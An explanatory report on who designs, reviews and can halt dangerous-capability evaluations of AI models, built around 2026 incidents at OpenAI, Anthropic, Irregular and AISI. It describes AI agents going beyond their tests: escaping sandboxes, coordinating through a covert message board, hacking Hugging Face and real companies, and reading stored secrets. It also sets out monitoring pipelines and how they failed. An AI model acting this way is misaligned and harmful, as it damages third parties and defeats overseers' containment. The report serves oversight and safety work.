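# Separation of duties, veto authority and review gates in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

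## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and who does the work of running one?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a weapon. AI developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release, and also bring in specialist firms and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Each attempt at a task is a run, and an evaluation may include thousands of runs. Testers often switch off some of a model's safeguards to see the worst it could do, so a careless test can itself cause harm.

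In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that AISI had counted 19 actions against real people and organisations in a test of its own. The question of who builds these tests, who checks them and who can stop them had been an internal matter, but it now became a public one.

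### What the tests measure

Shevlane and colleagues proposed an early framework for evaluating extreme risks. According to the review of earlier work in *FUSE* (2026), Phuong and colleagues then turned the idea into working tests of a model's ability to hack, self-proliferate (copy itself and keep itself running) and reason about itself. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has a longer list of dangerous capabilities, which includes chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation and the ability to do AI research.

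Some of these tests resemble written exams, while others measure how well people perform a task with a model's help. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes small experiments in which participants planned on paper how to acquire a biological weapon, some with a Claude model and some with only the internet. The groups with a recent model seemed to do better, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

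In tests of hacking ability, unlike these, the model runs commands, installs software and may work for hours towards a goal. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, treats such "agentic" evaluations as needing extra care, partly because somebody has to configure a sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which the model acts.

The standard example is a capture-the-flag exercise. As Anthropic describes it, testers give the model a fictional scenario and tell it that a secret piece of text, the flag, is on another machine in the network. The model has to break into that machine and retrieve the flag by any method it can find. Scoring is easy because the returned text either matches the flag or does not. But a match shows only that the model obtained the flag, so somebody has to read the record of the run to find out how.

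These exercises have become much harder. When Anthropic began running them in February 2025, it used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges, and its newest model solved about a third of them within five attempts. Its models could not succeed unaided on simulated networks of about 50 machines. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Testers have kept pace by using harder networks and longer runs, which also give a model more opportunity to do something nobody planned.

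Developers test models before release because the results affect what they do next. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the purpose as measuring a model's underlying abilities and working out which safeguards it needs before deployment. The company's frontier safety framework is a published policy that ties capability thresholds to required protections. Its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity covers, for example, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out that level after early tests of Astra, then an upcoming model, and it stepped up its testing of safeguards and security controls. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators without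 access before release cannot catch a dangerous ability until the public already has it.

### Why testers switch safeguards off

A released model normally has several protections. It is trained to refuse harmful requests, separate filters called classifiers block dangerous activity, and the developer monitors use. If a tester asks a fully protected model to break into a machine and it refuses, it scores zero, but the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or only refused to use it. An attacker who got around the refusals would soon find out. Charnock and colleagues use the term false negative for a test result that misses a dangerous ability the model has.

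Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do, for instance by giving it more tools, more time or fewer safeguards. One developer's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, commits the company's staff to using the highest settings, the best available tools and a model variant that almost never refuses. The company still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

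That modesty is justified. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw nobody discovered until after the system's release. Evaluators are therefore always under some pressure to try harder to elicit dangerous capabilities, which often means removing another constraint on the model.

Testers vary in how many safeguards they remove. In the Anthropic tests that went wrong, the models lacked the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. For some other tests, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version, which is less likely to refuse. In its July test, AISI switched off the developers' classifiers and left internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that a human attacker would have internet access too.

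With the safeguards gone, safety depends almost entirely on containment, which means keeping the model's actions and their effects inside the test's limits. A harmful action in a public product has to get past the model's training, the classifiers and the monitoring, but in a test, the environment's barriers and the people watching them may be the only protection left. Anthropic writes that testing without the usual safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and adds that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. After its own incident, OpenAI reported that running its hacking test with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT could reduce the rate at which models attacked the surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

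Safety during an evaluation depends mostly on containment, but also partly on the model's own conduct. One of Anthropic's models had already broken into its target when it worked out that the target was real and stopped unprompted. AISI concluded from its own case that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its boundaries. That seems right, because the test is meant to find out what an unfamiliar model will do.

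The same case shows that an agent (a model working through a task on its own with tools) can stay inside a sandbox without being contained. No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox in July, but agents still reached real people through an internet connection that the testers had left open on purpose.

### From an idea to a result

Zero Energy, the AISI test that the two OpenAI models solved, is a convenient example. A test of this kind involves six jobs, though their titles vary and one person in a small team may hold two or three of them. The field is young, and NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations were only beginning to emerge.

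The work starts with a test designer, who writes the tasks, prompts and scoring. The design for Zero Energy called for a fictional company with sensitive research, stronger defences than in an earlier AISI test, and no deliberately planted way in. The designer knows what the model will read and what counts as a fair solution, but usually cannot see whether the underlying machines match the prompt. Anthropic's prompts, for example, incorrectly stated that its models had no internet access. The task itself can also have faults that only show up later. In several of AISI's July runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope.

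An infrastructure engineer builds and configures the sandbox, the network and the credentials. AISI had help from SpecterOps, a US security company, and designing, building and securing the test took five months, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engineers know the configuration in detail, including its trade-offs. For example, one Windows protection stayed off in Zero Energy because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engineers are less likely to know what a new model will try.

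They also make ordinary mistakes. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router gave the models more access to the company's internal systems than intended. All the runs took place with the internet off, according to an AISI statement that Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, so the error weakened the measurement without giving the models a way onto the internet. A similar mistake on a connection to the outside world would have been a containment failure.

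The safety reviewer, who did not build the system under review, judges whether a run may start, continue or resume. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture of Zero Energy, the fictional company in the test. According to partly second-hand reporting in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the NCSC found no complete route to the target, and AISI's own review missed the router error. Reviewers ask whether the company is well defended to judge the quality of the test. A safety reviewer also has to ask where the model would end up if it did something nobody had thought of. For both questions, reviewers tend to work from diagrams, settings and the designer's account of the task. They may never look at the live network and can easily miss changes made after approval.

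An operator then chooses the model version, the number of attempts and the safeguards to leave on, and starts the run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, with a median of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, with a median of 42.6 hours, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. The newer model's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The operator knows which model is running and which safeguards are off, but nobody can read that much text as it appears. Without monitoring software, the operator sees little more than the cost so far and, eventually, a score.

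The first person to learn that something looks wrong may be an on-call responder, often from a security team that had no part in designing the test. Responders see alerts and network traffic, but usually lack the context to say whether the activity is part of the exercise. AISI's July case went fairly well in this respect. Its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, and the evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and was able to say that the agent had gone beyond its task. Staff ended all runs within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, when AISI had general security monitoring but nothing built specifically to watch the evaluation.

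The last of the six is the manager who needs the result, perhaps to choose safeguards, brief a government or keep a launch date. This person knows which decisions depend on the result and when it is due, but may know very little about how the test was set up. The manager often receives a few percentages and a judgement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that builds and runs such tests, reports that the model's average success rate in simulated network attacks was 100%, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In AISI's tests, the same model beat a hardened network in every completed run, though that network had no human defenders and lacked some protections. The two findings are compatible, but a manager who read only one could form a rather different idea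 of the risk from a manager who read only the other.

### Who decides what

Each of these people sees only part of the evaluation, so an organisation has to decide how they check one another. Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no single person or team can both make a risky change and approve it. For example, an engineer who opens a network connection would need someone else's approval to use it in a test. Charnock and colleagues list separation of duties among the access controls of other industries.

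A review gate is a point where work may not continue until it has passed stated checks and someone has approved it. At OpenAI, for example, newer models must undergo a "blocking" evaluation of their alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) before staff may use them internally.

Veto authority is the power to refuse or halt a run. A veto binds until a named person or body overrules it, whereas a colleague can ignore advice. Decision rights are a written statement of who decides what, including who may pause, end and restart a run. The Australian government's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise cyber tests of AI models. It tells organisations to make sure that operators can stop testing or isolate systems when they need to, so leaders and operators have different powers over the same test.

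It is easy to run together three decisions here: whether to run a test, whether to stop it, and whether to release the model.

The decision to run a test depends on whether the environment can contain the model without the missing safeguards. Someone has to decide before seeing the result, based on a guess about what the model can do, and that guess can be badly wrong. AISI had expected no public model to complete Zero Energy in 2026, according to Diario TI, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI also admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

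The decision to stop a test must be made within minutes or hours, on partial evidence, and usually by people who did not approve the start. Stopping by mistake costs some money and delays the result, while continuing by mistake may harm people who never agreed to take part. Deciding to restart is more like deciding whether to run the test in the first place. After its July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most evaluation activity around the start of October, once it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed its test designs (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

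The developer decides whether to release the public version of a model, which has its safeguards back on. AISI can run, stop and restart its own tests without approving or blocking the release of anyone's model. A strict release process gives no protection during testing, and it may never apply to a developer's most dangerous model. The model that OpenAI found mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

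## Why did OpenAI's test keep running after warnings, and who can stop one now?

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks before their models broke into Hugging Face, and more signs two weeks before and in the final week. The tests went on because each person with relevant information had only part of it, and apparently because a run continued unless somebody made the case for stopping it. In August OpenAI reversed that default for its most serious alarms, so staff on duty should now pause a run unless they can show the alarm is false.

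Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, so it is largely the company's account of its own conduct. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour the same day.

The evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in software. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but could install software packages through Artifactory, an internal service that fetched them from the internet. The agents also left messages for one another on Artifactory and reached the internet through it, which nobody had planned.

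### What staff knew in May and June

The first signs came in May, while OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Some tasks depended on files that the agents could not reach. On 12 May an agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file, and other agents found such notes and added their own. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory to exchange notes, as well as instances of internet access that the run did not allow.

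So one team had already seen the two things that later mattered most. Whoever ran the training could presumably have stopped it or asked the security staff to close the route. OpenAI does not say which team it was, whom it told, or whether anyone considered stopping. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, claims that the team decided not to interfere and not to pass the information up. That may be true, but OpenAI's published account doesn't establish it, because the record would look much the same if the team had noticed something odd and failed to see its importance.

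Missing the warning was unusually harmful because the runs were shaping new models. One of them was the research prototype that later did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report, describes a training run that contributed to this model. During that run, agents probed their surroundings more and more often, and the training rewarded some of this probing. Stopping the runs in May might have made OpenAI's network safer and its July model better behaved.

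The next warning came from ExploitGym itself. On 26 June agents in one of its runs gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day a security tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) singled out this decision when the technical report appeared.

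The responders had a largely correct description of the problem two weeks before the breach. They seem to have missed only that the agents already had administrator control, which OpenAI discovered on 5 July.

OpenAI does not explain the advice. One possible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. Security staff would investigate if an accountant's laptop started scanning the company network, but they may assume that a scan from a hacking evaluation is part of the test. This is a guess, but it fits a general difficulty with these tests, which is that the behaviour testers want to measure resembles the behaviour that should worry them.

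It is also unclear who had the authority to decide. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised", which could mean that they decided or that they made a recommendation to whoever owned the evaluation. If they could only recommend, the people with the best information about the alarm had no veto.

Stopping that run would not have prevented the July breach, which came from later runs on a rebuilt service. But it would probably have led somebody to ask how far the agents had got. The agents kept control of Artifactory for another week.

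### The restart on 7 July

The agents were eventually detected because their traffic overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had created, along with other unauthorised changes, and opened a security incident. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known flaws and brought up a rebuilt version early on 6 July. OpenAI also told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw.

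Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

The response repaired the compromised server quickly and fairly thoroughly, but it was much too narrow as a basis for restarting a dangerous test. The leaders who handled the incident did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. The rebuild cleared the board from the live service only as a side effect. Agents running the same research model then went back to the same evaluation with access to the repaired service.

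OpenAI does not say who approved the restart, or whether that person had read the findings of 27 June. The restart was probably the easiest decision in the sequence to get right. The on-call staff in June had to judge a live run on partial evidence. By 7 July the server had been rebuilt, the responders knew that agents had taken over the previous one, and a few more days of investigation would only have delayed the restart. Someone with the authority to refuse could have asked why agents with separate tasks had been working together, and whether the repair would prevent them from doing it again.

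### Eleven days until the next alarm

The agents had a new message board by the afternoon of 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. The outside investigators found that around 1,200 agents used the board and around 700 took part in the attack (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

Nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing during these days, so the question of who could stop the run hardly arose. The company had software that checks a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misconduct, but had not applied it to these evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its largest training runs, which it considered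 the riskiest work. That ranking is hard to defend for a hacking test with some of its safeguards switched off, but it was a considered decision, and somebody could have challenged it beforehand.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

The alarm that finally ended the evaluation concerned OpenAI's own network and came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including keys and login credentials, and took control of a machine underneath their sandbox. On 20 July OpenAI blocked all new launches of ExploitGym, found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that it and Hugging Face were probably investigating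 the same incident.

OpenAI also found it harder to stop the model than to stop the evaluation. It believed it had shut down all work with that family of research models by 23 July, but on 29 July staff found another version still in use. Someone with full authority to stop a model can do so only if somebody knows everywhere it is running.

OpenAI judges the earlier warnings slightly differently in its two publications of 26 August. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the summary that they "should have". "Should have" seems right, at least for 27 June, when the responders already understood most of what was happening.

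### Faults that a reviewer could have seen

The agents relied partly on previously unknown software flaws, which a reviewer could not fairly be expected to predict. But anyone who looked at the login settings and past results could have seen two weaknesses in the set-up in advance.

Many research workloads used the same credential to log in to Artifactory. This was deliberate, since it let agents fetch software packages easily. It also let runs that OpenAI intended to keep apart write to the same place under the same name. The agents built their first message board using only the login OpenAI had given them, without needing a software flaw. A shared login also makes it harder to tell which run did what, and responders can't revoke it for one run without revoking it for all of them.

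OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, and the agents built their second board without it. So a reviewer who had objected only to the credential would have made it harder for the agents to cooperate, but would not have stopped them. It would have been more useful to object that supposedly isolated runs could all write to a shared service.

The other weakness was in the tasks. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some might be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

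The likely explanation is that persistent agents with impossible tasks and very large reasoning budgets ran out of legitimate things to try. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and the testers gave some agents far more room to reason than OpenAI's public products allow. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their task was harder and when they had reasoned for longer.

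An evaluation of this kind needs some tasks that no model has solved, because it is meant to show whether a new model can do things that older models could not. A reviewer therefore could not simply have deleted all 198 tasks, but could have asked for evidence that each one had a solution, and for tighter time limits and closer monitoring where there was no such evidence. An agent also needs an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI says it now trains its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken. This should help, though it relies on the model behaving well.

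### Who can stop a run under the new rules

In August, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.

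The people paged may end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is sensible to require only a pause, because a pause is easier to undo and people will do it more readily on weak evidence.

It is less clear how binding the duty is. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes procedures that call for an immediate pause once the 30 minutes are up, but OpenAI's own word is "expected". The company does not say whether a manager may overrule a responder who has paused a run, or what happens if a responder lets one continue. Both details matter to an engineer deciding whether to interrupt a colleague's expensive experiment.

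In August, OpenAI was working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if the paged staff did not respond within a short time. It was also building tools to halt every run of a given type, model or task at once, which would have been useful on 19 July. By the end of October, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*, the monitoring system could automatically halt affected work in critical cases until someone had investigated.

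The company has promised to clarify who can make which decisions when a model misbehaves, from pausing an activity and isolating systems to approving the return to normal. It has also promised a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs. Responders had evidence of both on 27 June, so under such a list they would have had to escalate the matter rather than settle it alone.

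### Who has to prove what

On 27 June the responders had a strange alarm, a partial explanation and no proof of harm to anyone outside, and the run continued. Under the new rule, the same evidence should lead to a pause, because anyone who wants a run to continue has to show that nothing is wrong. Staff no longer need to prove there is a problem before they interrupt it.

The change affects only doubtful cases. Under either rule, a reasonable team would stop a run for an obvious breach and continue it after an obvious false alarm. But most early warnings are doubtful, including all those OpenAI had before 5 July.

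The June case shows a gap in the rule. The alarm was valid because agents were acting outside the limits of their test. But the responders had traced the scan to a known evaluation with no outside hacker involved, and someone in a hurry could call that a false alarm. For the rule to work, an alarm should count as false only when the activity was within the run's permitted limits. Somebody must write those limits down before the run begins, in enough detail for a responder who has never seen the test to apply them within half an hour.

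### When does a pause pay for itself?

The case for pausing on weak evidence rests mostly on a comparison of expected losses. If C is the loss from a pause, B is the loss from a breach, and p is the chance that the alarm is real, then letting the run continue loses p × B on average. Pausing loses C, so it is the better choice whenever p is greater than C ÷ B.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause costs $50,000 in lost computing time and delay, and a breach costs $10 million. Then C ÷ B is 0.005, so pausing costs less on average than continuing whenever the chance of a real breach exceeds 0.5%, or one in 200. A team could pause for 200 alarms, 199 of them false, and still break even if the remaining pause prevented a breach. If the chance is 2%, continuing costs $200,000 on average, four times as much as the pause.

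Most people would instinctively ignore an alarm that is 98% likely to be false. A responder who asks whether there has "really" been a breach is using a probability threshold closer to 50% for pausing. If a pause costs $50,000, that threshold makes sense only if a breach would cost $100,000.

The threshold for pausing depends on how much damage a pause can still prevent and whose losses count. If half the damage is already done when the alarm sounds, the threshold rises from 0.5% to 1%. In July, much of the harm fell on Hugging Face. If a company counted only its own share of the damage, say $1 million, it would not pause until the chance of a breach reached 5%. Even 5% is far below the confidence people usually want before they interrupt someone's work.

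The same method helps to explain why OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes instead of requiring an immediate pause. If 2% of alarms are real and staff can clear 80% of the false ones within half an hour, waiting avoids a pause for about 78% of alarms and saves roughly $39,000 per alarm on average. But a real breach might do its damage during the wait. If the chance of that is 10%, waiting costs an average of $20,000 per alarm (2% × 10% × $10 million), which is less than it saves. If the chance is above about 20%, pausing before investigating is better.

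In July the agents took just under 13 hours to get from a single machine at Hugging Face to administrator control across several groups of machines. The 30 minutes that staff have after an alert is short by comparison, but the full delay may be closer to an hour, because the system has up to 30 minutes to send the alert. More capable models will probably also work faster, so OpenAI should revise the staff's 30 minutes with each new model.

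### Won't staff learn to ignore the alarms?

People who have dealt with 199 false alarms will give the next one less attention, but the calculation treats every alarm as if it were the first. Requiring people to respond to very unlikely breaches seems bound to produce many false alarms.

This is a serious objection, because a more sensitive monitor can protect people less. If a monitor detects 99% of breaches but pages staff so often that they handle only half of its alarms properly, they respond properly to about 50% of breaches. If it detects only 90% but pages rarely enough that staff handle 95% of its alarms properly, they respond properly to about 86%.

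OpenAI lets software deal with most of the false alarms. It described the system in a post of 29 October, which Diario TI reported in some detail. Detectors that use little compute first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity, and OpenAI has set them to flag too much. A second model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools, and an investigating agent then reconstructs the whole case. For sensitive work, a last automated check compares the agent's transcript with network records and determines whether to alert a person.

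This arrangement lets the early detectors be very sensitive without overloading anyone, but each later stage may also discard a real alarm. OpenAI partly guards against mistakes at the first stage by passing on a random 5% of the traffic that the detectors did not flag. This sample should reveal kinds of misconduct that the detectors systematically miss, although a rare event could easily fall in the other 95%.

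The 30-minute rule also makes inattention less dangerous. Previously, if a responder ignored an alarm, the run continued by default. Now an unresolved alarm should lead to a pause, and a working automatic stop will pause the run even if everyone is asleep.

Responders fatigued by too many false alarms may also start dismissing alarms after a quick look. The best protection is probably for someone else to recheck a sample of the cleared alarms and count the mistakes. If there are many, the company should improve the monitor or put more people on duty. Giving tired staff a longer deadline would only let a real breach run longer.

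### How the new system has performed

OpenAI has tested the new monitors on a recording of the July incident. In the test, the first alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company believes this would have given its responders time to intervene before the models could access external services.

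These are OpenAI's own figures, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation of the replay has appeared. While investigating the incident, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitoring better at recognising the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If the monitors in the replay included those improvements, a good score was to be expected, because they were tested on behaviour they had been improved to recognise. RBC-Ukraine reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safety systems and found several weaknesses.

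More importantly, a replay can show when an alarm would have sounded, but not whether anyone would have stopped the run. On 27 June an alarm sounded and people investigated it competently, but the run continued.

On 20 September, a model in an OpenAI training run was trying to identify the writer of a blog post in an environment that should have had no live internet access. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case, its structured argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would notice if it did. The first assumption was wrong, but according to OpenAI, the monitors flagged the activity within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

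The run then continued for about two and a half hours. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes OpenAI's report, the run should have stopped automatically but did not, which led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped at all. Staff eventually stopped it by hand. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) gave the failed shutdown as much prominence as the escape, while Business Today's account of the October post mentioned only the quick detection.

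OpenAI seems to have written the 30-minute rule for breaches like unauthorised internet access. If the rule applied here, staff should have paused the run about two hours earlier than they did. The delay seems to have done little harm, because the agent had only been asking a chatbot questions. But OpenAI had published the rule a month earlier, and the staff on duty were still unsure what it required.

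The failed automatic stop may have made the staff's judgement worse. If they expect a dangerous run to shut itself down, they can easily assume that a run is safe because it is still going. OpenAI could tell responders to ignore what the automatic stop has done and count their own 30 minutes from when the page arrives. It could also trigger false emergencies occasionally to check that both the software and the staff respond.

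OpenAI handled the restart more carefully than it had in July, when it restarted its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server. This time it paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until staff had confirmed that the gap was closed and carried out further attack tests on the system. It added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the escape, and decided not to resume training the model involved. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, pointed out that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

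## Who is responsible for containment when an outside organisation runs the test?

In its July incident, OpenAI owned the model and the network and employed the staff who could stop the run. When a contractor runs a test, the developer supplies the model and the contractor supplies the sandbox, so they can each assume that the other has checked whether the sandbox is sealed. That seems to have happened between Anthropic and the testing firm Irregular. The developer decides who receives a model without the usual safeguards and can normally withdraw it, so it should carry the final responsibility for containment and do more than ask the contractor to be careful.

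### What went wrong between Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records for tests in which a model had reached the internet by mistake. Staff began on 23 July and stopped all the company's cyber evaluations that day after finding worrying transcripts. Among 141,006 runs, they found three incidents involving six runs, all in environments that Irregular had built. Four of the runs affected the same company, where the model obtained credentials and got into a database of real customer or business records. In another run, malicious software from a model ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth, a model broke into an unrelated company's application.

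Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to it. The company blames a "misunderstanding" with its partner and says that neither firm knew about the connection until July.

Neither firm's account explains exactly what they misunderstood, but together the accounts suggest how it could have happened. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm varies its set-ups between experiments and sometimes needs to give models controlled internet access, because real attackers have it. Most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations run without internet access, and the company tells its models so. An Anthropic employee used to offline environments could therefore write "no internet access" in a prompt without thinking that anyone needed to check. An engineer at Irregular, used to both kinds of environment,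 could assume the customer had asked for an open connection, or read the prompt and conclude that somebody had already confirmed the environment was offline.

Anthropic and Irregular may each have relied on the other to check containment. This is a guess, but it would explain a missed check without anyone having been lazy. Anthropic had hired specialists in building test environments, and Irregular had a customer that presumably knew what it had ordered. Irregular also typically has only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models, and people working that quickly are likely to skip a check that is nobody's particular job.

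In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It lists several checks that might have caught the problem, including testing every path to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live. It adds that both firms could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

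Irregular also made a mistake. Its engineers invent company names for their scenarios and usually check that no real company or website uses them, but they missed a little-known domain that matched one of the names. The mistake would have been harmless in a sealed sandbox. The other incidents show that the open connection was dangerous even without a matching name.

The two accounts seem to differ on how many evaluation scenarios were involved. Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic writes that each of its incidents involved a different one. Irregular may be referring only to the case with the matching name, which is the focus of its post. If Anthropic is right, more than one scenario had an open connection, which suggests a missing check more than one engineer's mistake.

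A former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, that many security professionals would regard the error as "sloppy" and that an ordinary cybersecurity company could face lawsuits for similar mistakes. That seems fair, since security firms routinely run dangerous software in sandboxes and their customers expect those sandboxes to work. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This is a good attitude, but it doesn't specify what an engineer at either firm should check before the next run.

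### The search that missed an incident

Anthropic's July search covered only the runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR, it found another set of runs that had been connected to the internet. These included a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September. The incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in an environment from the same partner. It brought the total to seven runs and moved the earliest known incident back by about three months.

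The search went wrong in much the same way as the tests had, because staff decided where to look based on an incomplete understanding of which tests were connected. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from work unrelated to hacking. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for a closer reading by Claude, which found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

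Other testers have also been searching their records. AISI has scanned around 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). At the end of August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Anthropic's experience is a reason for some caution when a first search finds nothing, particularly if the tester used its own configuration records to choose which runs to include.

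### Why is it not enough to check a sample afterwards?

Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally used software to review only a sample of transcripts after the runs finished. It has not published the sample size, so the rates below are illustrative.

If six transcripts are bad and a reviewer reads a random fraction f of the full set, the chance of missing any one bad transcript is 1 − f. The chance of missing all six is about (1 − f)⁶, so the chance of including at least one is about 1 − (1 − f)⁶. With 141,006 runs, a 1% sample is about 1,400 transcripts and has a 6% chance of including a bad one. A 10% sample is about 14,000 transcripts and has a 47% chance. To reach 95%, the reviewer would have to read about 39% of the transcripts, or about 55,000.

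Even if a 10% sample of runs had caught one of Anthropic's three July incidents, it would probably have missed at least one of the others. Two of the incidents consisted of a single run each, so the sample would have had a 10% chance of including each of them. The chance of catching all three would have been about 0.3%.

These figures also hold only if the reviewer recognises every bad run they read. Irregular explains that this is difficult because the record of a hacking test is full of activity that would look alarming anywhere else, and the incidents usually came late, after hundreds of steps. If a reviewer recognised only half of the bad runs, the 10% sample's chance of success would fall from 47% to about 26%. Automated reviewers can miss bad runs too. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the run with the malicious software, because the model's written reasoning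 described the environment as a simulation.

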